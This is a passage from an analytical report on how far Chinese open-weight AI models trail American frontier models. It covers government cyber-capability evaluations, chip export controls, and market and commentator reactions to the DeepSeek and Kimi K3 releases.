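The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in one field, cyber. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports AISI's own tests of V4 Pro and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June.

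On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro roughly matched one from five months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

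The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the comparison does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, as CAISI did in its agent tests. This favours expensive models. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with V4 Pro as with Opus 4.5.

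### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the model hardest to reconcile with a lag of six months or more. When Moonshot presented it on 16 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for a week, Claude Fable 5 for five weeks and Claude Opus 4.8 for seven. Moonshot said K3 still trailed Sol and Fable overall. But according to scaling01, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable on 12.

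K3 also took first place in Arena's test of front-end code, the part of a program that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports a rating of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, which means people would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved only about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

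The estimated lag depends on which of these abilities a measure includes. Scaling01 compared K3's scores on two indexes, the ECI and one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

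Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Moonshot's own selection has a similar bias. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 test agents or vision and none test hacking or long texts. The ECI is a better measure of general ability because it accounts for how hard each test is. However, scaling01 calculated K3's ECI of 155.5 from early results, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, so K3's rank among the American models was uncertain.

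Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag and that China had caught up. Mowshowitz put the lag at at least four months and most likely six, and noted that K3's preliminary ECI fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz thought that its post-training was closer to the frontier, which fits K3's uneven results, since post-training can quickly improve particular skills such as front-end coding.

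None of these lags includes the time developers use a model internally before release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February. Scaling01 puts Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. That forward-looking lag would be nearly twice the backward-looking one because the American trend line is steeper.

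The largest shortfall appeared in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release and last updated on 12 August, describes the two institutes' joint tests. One of them, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The highest level of success is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it for an average of 20.

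| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder suggests that the limits of distillation may explain part of this weakness, but the zero also understates K3's ability. K3 made partial progress on many of the flaws, scoring 32% overall against GLM-5.2's 24%, and it completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models did so in six or seven of ten. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The institutes called the results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders.

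### Reported delays since November 2026

No measurement of the lag yet reflects any effect of the rule on remote access, which came into force on 19 November 2026. The evidence so far consists of companies' statements, anonymous sources and forecasts.

Tencent gave the clearest warning. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on Chinese chips. The company was not short of money, since its capital spending had risen more than sixfold in a year, to $12.2 billion in the third quarter.

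Alibaba has not announced any model delays. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know how the rule would affect its Qwen models, but that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Wu also said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, that same week (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

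Z.ai is the only company so far reported to have missed a release date. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The chip rule was only days old when Z.ai missed the date, so it can hardly have been the main cause. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.ai instead released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times as large.

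According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Moonshot is expected to take twelve months or more between major releases, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. The longer interval would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as K3 did. If the lag grows by a day each day between releases, it averages the lag at release plus half the interval, so going from six months to twelve adds three months. Releases by other Chinese companies would reduce the effect on China's overall lag.

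In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Counterpoint Research analyst Wei Sun said Chinese model development was already being delayed, but cited the same statements by Tencent and Alibaba. Experts in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected a chip shortage in the short term and a stronger incentive for China to develop its own chips.

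Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be as long as nine months. That would be about four months longer than K3's lag on the ECI, and roughly what the formula in the previous section gives for a doubling of the compute gap if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year. It would be well below the 14-month lag of early 2024 and close to CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro.

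### What the lags show about the controls

By July 2026, K3 had roughly matched the best American models of February. The measurements show that the controls have not so far kept Chinese developers years behind. Assuming the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a five-month lag corresponds to an effective compute gap of about 2.3-fold if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, or 3.8-fold if it improves tenfold.

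These estimates do not show how long the lag would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's series begins in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Its early part cannot serve as a baseline either. The lag was longest before May 2024, even though Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for much of that time, and it shortened as the rules became stricter. The stricter rules are unlikely to have caused that improvement. Chinese companies were still catching up with ChatGPT in 2023, and they later gained from published methods and distillation.

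Chips also affect models long after they are sold. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the US banned new sales of the H800s it was trained on. K3 came out when the controls were much stricter on paper, but The Information reported that Nvidia chips in other countries had been decisive for its development, according to KIberblick. K3's short lag is therefore evidence of what Moonshot could do with rented American chips, but only weak evidence of how it would have done without them.

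France's Mistral AI can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, yet its Mistral Medium 3 had an ECI of about 135 in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's R1 reached 139. Access to chips alone evidently doesn't keep a company near the frontier. But Mistral also differs from DeepSeek in money, staff and strategy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls.

The new rule could provide better evidence, since it cuts off a source of compute that Chinese companies were using heavily. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences, and large training runs take months, so the effect should show mainly in models from mid-2027 onward. Even then, it will be hard to separate from the effect of safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic were strengthening at the same time.

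## How the DeepSeek and Kimi shocks were interpreted

In late December 2024, DeepSeek published its report on V3, which gave a training cost of $5.576 million. Stock markets barely reacted. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. By 26 January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT, as Ball recounted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025).

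The next day, a Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Fortune (2025) reported that the company lost roughly $600 billion in market value and that the Nasdaq Composite index fell more than 3%. It also reported falls of more than 19% for the chip designer Broadcom and more than 15% for TSMC. That evening, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several federal departments, NASA and Congress later blocked their staff from using Chinese AI.

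### Why investors reacted a month after V3

Investors could have learned the technical facts long before Nvidia's shares crashed. V3's report had been public for a month and R1's for a week. Results from a preview of R1 had been public since November, as Heim and Huang pointed out in ChinaTalk that January. US markets were closed on 20 January, the day R1 was released, but Nvidia's shares then traded for four days before the crash.

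In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 was much less interesting as engineering. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention because it showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. Anyone could also try R1 in a free app, whereas few people outside the field would notice that V3 had made an ordinary chatbot cheaper to train.

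Mowshowitz adds that people connected R1 with V3's $6 million and compared that figure with American companies' entire budgets. R1 also arrived just before a series of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that those companies were still ahead. Analysts interviewed for a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald blamed high share prices, the belief that a few companies would keep dominating AI, and surprise that a little-known startup had done so well.

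The crash therefore followed a surge of public attention, not new technical information, and its size says little about how large DeepSeek's advance was.

### A Sputnik moment

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the US responded by spending heavily on science, education and space. The comparison implied that a rival had pulled ahead and that Americans had to respond.

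The Sputnik comparison fits the reaction to R1 better than it fits the technology. Sputnik was the first satellite, but OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 came out. Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones in late 2026.

After Sputnik, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that didn't exist. Mowshowitz sees a similar pattern after R1. Both admirers of China and people who wanted a tougher policy towards it were eager to hear that it had caught up, and people in Washington kept returning to the idea.

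### Whether the controls had failed

By January 2025 the chip controls were more than two years old, and some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by then. According to Ball, DeepSeek's R1 led commentators and policymakers to ask whether the controls had failed. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, was losing sales because of the controls, said in May that they had failed.

Heim and Sihao Huang replied that the controls had not yet had time to work. They argued that effective restrictions began only in October 2023, because the H800, which was about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, had been legal until then. Chinese companies were still using data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. They said the real test of the controls would come when the Chinese companies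 had to upgrade or expand.

They also predicted that the shortage would limit how many users a company could serve, how much synthetic training data it could generate and how many experiments it could run, though export controls could hardly stop a single training run. Heim had a stake in the argument because he had co-authored the 2023 paper by Pilz and colleagues on how efficiency gains spread AI capabilities, but the prediction was specific enough to check.

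This interpretation has held up fairly well. Chinese companies kept completing large training runs, including those for V4, LongCat-2.0 and K3, but had trouble serving the trained models to customers. DeepSeek admitted in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's release because it was short of compute, though overloaded servers are common just after a release.

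Chinese companies' choices also suggest that they are short of compute. Tencent is cutting some loss-making businesses to free up money for chips, according to the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper. The newspaper also reports an expert's estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents 60–70% of its compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that limited compute makes publishing a model's parameters more attractive, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

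A lack of money is another possible cause, besides chip controls. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites a Rhodium Group estimate that China is building AI infrastructure at only 15–20% of the American level. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the US. Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, expects a lack of money to be "probably more decisive" than the controls in the long run.

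DeepSeek has changed its account of what limits it. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng blamed the chip embargo, not a lack of money, but Stan now quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Both explanations could be true, since the controls raise the price of compute and the largest training runs have become much more expensive.

### Amodei's falling cost curve

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and that it made chip controls more important. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1's release, and his company competes with DeepSeek.

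Amodei's argument starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If costs fall about fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much by the time of V3. Amodei judged V3 worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so on that trend it should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts depends on Sonnet's exact training cost, which Amodei didn't disclose. If V3 was on trend, Sonnet cost eight times as much, or about $45 million. V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost $30 million, but cheaper if Sonnet cost $60 million. The factor of two is also Amodei's own judgement. His conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" is plausible, and the comparison with GPT-4 earlier in this report also puts V3 close to a trend, but outsiders can't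 check his calculation.

Amodei also expected companies to spend all the savings from efficiency gains on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much more. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would probably be built in 2026 or 2027, and would still require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have the chips. Well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them, and since AI can help build better AI, a temporary American lead might become a lasting one.

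Amodei was right about the American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. He also expected the gap in chips to grow. In early 2025 he guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies, based on an unconfirmed report that it had 50,000. If DeepSeek still had only that many at the end of 2025, OpenAI had over thirty times as much compute.

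Two of Amodei's other predictions were less accurate. He thought that $1 billion of smuggling could be hidden but $10 billion would be hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues estimate that smugglers have since passed both limits. Amodei's argument for controls depends on enforcement, so these estimates weaken it considerably if they are right.

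Amodei expected that the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models would end quickly, as reinforcement learning became more expensive. But Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, among others, have since released strong reasoning models. Distillation may have helped them do it for less than he expected.

### Less demand for compute, or more

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if a good model could be trained on 2,048 of them. Two days before the crash, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge fund analyst, had listed DeepSeek's efficiency among several threats to Nvidia in an essay, *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*.

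Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made engines worth using in many more places. Nadella expected AI use to grow in the same way as AI became more efficient. Microsoft stood to benefit if he was right, since it sells computing power and was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

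Efficiency raises total demand only if use grows faster than the cost of each use falls. Suppose a method needs 1/k as much compute per answer, the price falls by the same factor, and the number of answers people want grows by k^ε. Total compute then changes by a factor of:

k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

The exponent ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. With a tenfold gain in efficiency and ε = 1.5, people would want about 32 times as many answers, and total compute would rise 3.2-fold. With ε = 0.5, they would want only 3.2 times as many, and total compute would fall by about two thirds. The paradox therefore holds only if ε is above 1, and in January 2025 nobody knew whether that was true for AI.

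Spending has since risen sharply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they invested in all of 2024. They plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole, almost three times the 2024 total. Not all of this money goes on chips, but Nvidia's sales show the same trend. The company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua.

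Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected AI to need less compute soon were wrong. These figures do not prove that the Jevons paradox explains the growth in demand, because AI models also became much more capable, and reasoning models use far more compute per question than earlier chatbots. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* attributes the growth after January 2025 to reasoning models, including DeepSeek's own. Their effect is hard to separate from that of lower prices.

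High spending doesn't show that the money was well spent, either. By October 2026, investors had almost the opposite worry from January 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fears about up to $828 billion of investment by five technology companies helped cause a large fall in share prices.

DeepSeek's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence against the idea that efficient developers need little compute. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), the company was seeking up to 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) from investors in October 2026, with computing power as the main priority. It was also reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the same article. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts the final amount raised at nearly $16 billion.

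### Why DeepSeek V4 caused little stir

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*, an essay by the blogger Weijin. The rise probably had little to do with V4, but investors clearly did not panic.

| Release | Day of trading | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 January 2025, a week after release | −17% |
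| DeepSeek-V4 | 24 April 2026, the day of release | More than +4% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026, the day after release | −1.2% by early afternoon |

V4 was less impressive relative to its competitors than R1, which had seemed far ahead of other Chinese models. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) said that V4 clearly trailed the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones.

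Investors' expectations had also changed. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that share prices already reflected the likelihood of new competitors. Researchers everywhere had been working on efficient designs for more than a year, so V4's design was less surprising. If that is right, a model can be important even if markets react quietly to its release. V4 processed long texts much more efficiently, which was a considerable technical advance, but few investors would have noticed it.

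McGuire took V4 as evidence that the controls were working. He had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls. He argued that the US led by about seven months, partly thanks to the controls, and that closing the remaining loopholes could extend the lead to years.

Extending the lag to years would require a very large change. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold, the delay formula given earlier implies that a two-year lag requires an effective gap of 49-fold. Rhodium's largest projected gap for 2030 is 17-fold. McGuire's estimate is realistic only if the controls almost stop the growth of China's chip supply, or if the leaders speed up because AI helps to improve itself.

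### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 less than three months later. A week before that, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". According to Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested it would happen in early 2027.

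Many observers concluded that the American lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited K3's results in Arena's rankings. According to Flanders-China, Ryan Fedasiuk titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and put the remaining gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Only the narrower of the two indexes in the previous section supports an estimate that short. Axios itself gave reasons for caution, including distillation, smuggled chips and the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release.

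Sceptics thought K3 was good but not surprising. Mowshowitz objected that Axios had inferred too much from one ranking. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, agreed with him that K3 was roughly on trend. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects took a middle position, calling K3 "a true frontier model" and estimating that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models compete with K3, agreed in *Import AI 465* that the gap was closing. But he suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on common tests, somewhat reducing its general ability. On hacking, the government tests of K3 supported the sceptics.

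K3's price advantage was also smaller than R1's had been. When R1 came out, it cost a twenty-seventh as much to use as o1. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4. Because K3 tends to write long answers, cost per task is a better measure than price per token. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5.

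Share prices fell, but far less than in January 2025. By the early afternoon of 17 July, the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.0%. TSMC fell 7%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Z.ai fell almost 30%, more than any of the American companies, which suggests investors saw K3 as a threat to other open-weight developers as well as to the American leaders. Investors had begun selling chip shares before K3, and The Next Web also blames disappointing company results, the war in Iran and worries about interest rates.

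The argument about the controls also resumed. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind said that both the controls and the huge American investments rested on the assumption that computing power determines capability. Somaia thought a small, skilled team could make up for much of the shortage of computing power, though it might not be able to afford to serve the resulting model. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis agreed about the team but pointed out that Moonshot could rent chips abroad. The US government restricted such rentals four months later.

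### Mistakes on both sides

Many people mistook the cost of one training run, DeepSeek V3's, for the cost of the company's whole research programme. It would also be a mistake to count the cost of all DeepSeek's servers as the cost of V3.

People have also announced trends on the basis of single models. In April 2026, McGuire saw no sign in V4 that the gap was shrinking and thought it might even be widening. In July, Axios wrote that the American lead had disappeared. DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3 came out 12 weeks apart, and the controls hardly changed in between. The two companies have different staff and different access to chips, so neither model is a good measure of China as a whole. Mowshowitz lists ten releases between R1 and K3, nearly all of them Chinese, that could each have set off a similar scare.

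A third mistake is to ignore how long a rule takes to have an effect. People who declared the controls a failure in January 2025 were judging them by a model that DeepSeek had trained on legally sold chips. Supporters can make the same mistake by crediting a recent rule with a gap that existed before it, or by attributing a model's delay to the November 2026 rule when the model was already late. They can also excuse any disappointing result by saying that the controls need more time. That claim can't be proved wrong if it is always available, so it matters that Heim and Huang said what to look for.

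Many commentators found support for what they already believed. Amodei had wanted stronger controls before R1 and wanted them even more afterwards. McGuire treated a disappointing Chinese model as a reason to tighten the controls. Others drew the same conclusion from K3's success, because Moonshot had used rented American chips. Opponents can likewise cite K3 as evidence that the controls failed, and V4's use of Huawei chips as evidence that they backfired.

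David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, used K3 to argue against regulating American AI companies. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote about bans on new data centres and proposals to require government approval of models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that he had argued for this approach for years. K3's test results are evidence of what Moonshot can do, but they don't show that any rule had slowed an American company.

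A commentator's interests don't by themselves make an argument wrong, and it can be hard to tell how much they matter. Dean Ball defended open-weight models in January 2025, when he was at a university research centre. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, and he warned that open-weight models discourage investment and could lead to "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. The Decoder pointed out his employer's interest, but in 2024, long before OpenAI hired him, Ball had written that frontier models might one day become too dangerous to publish.
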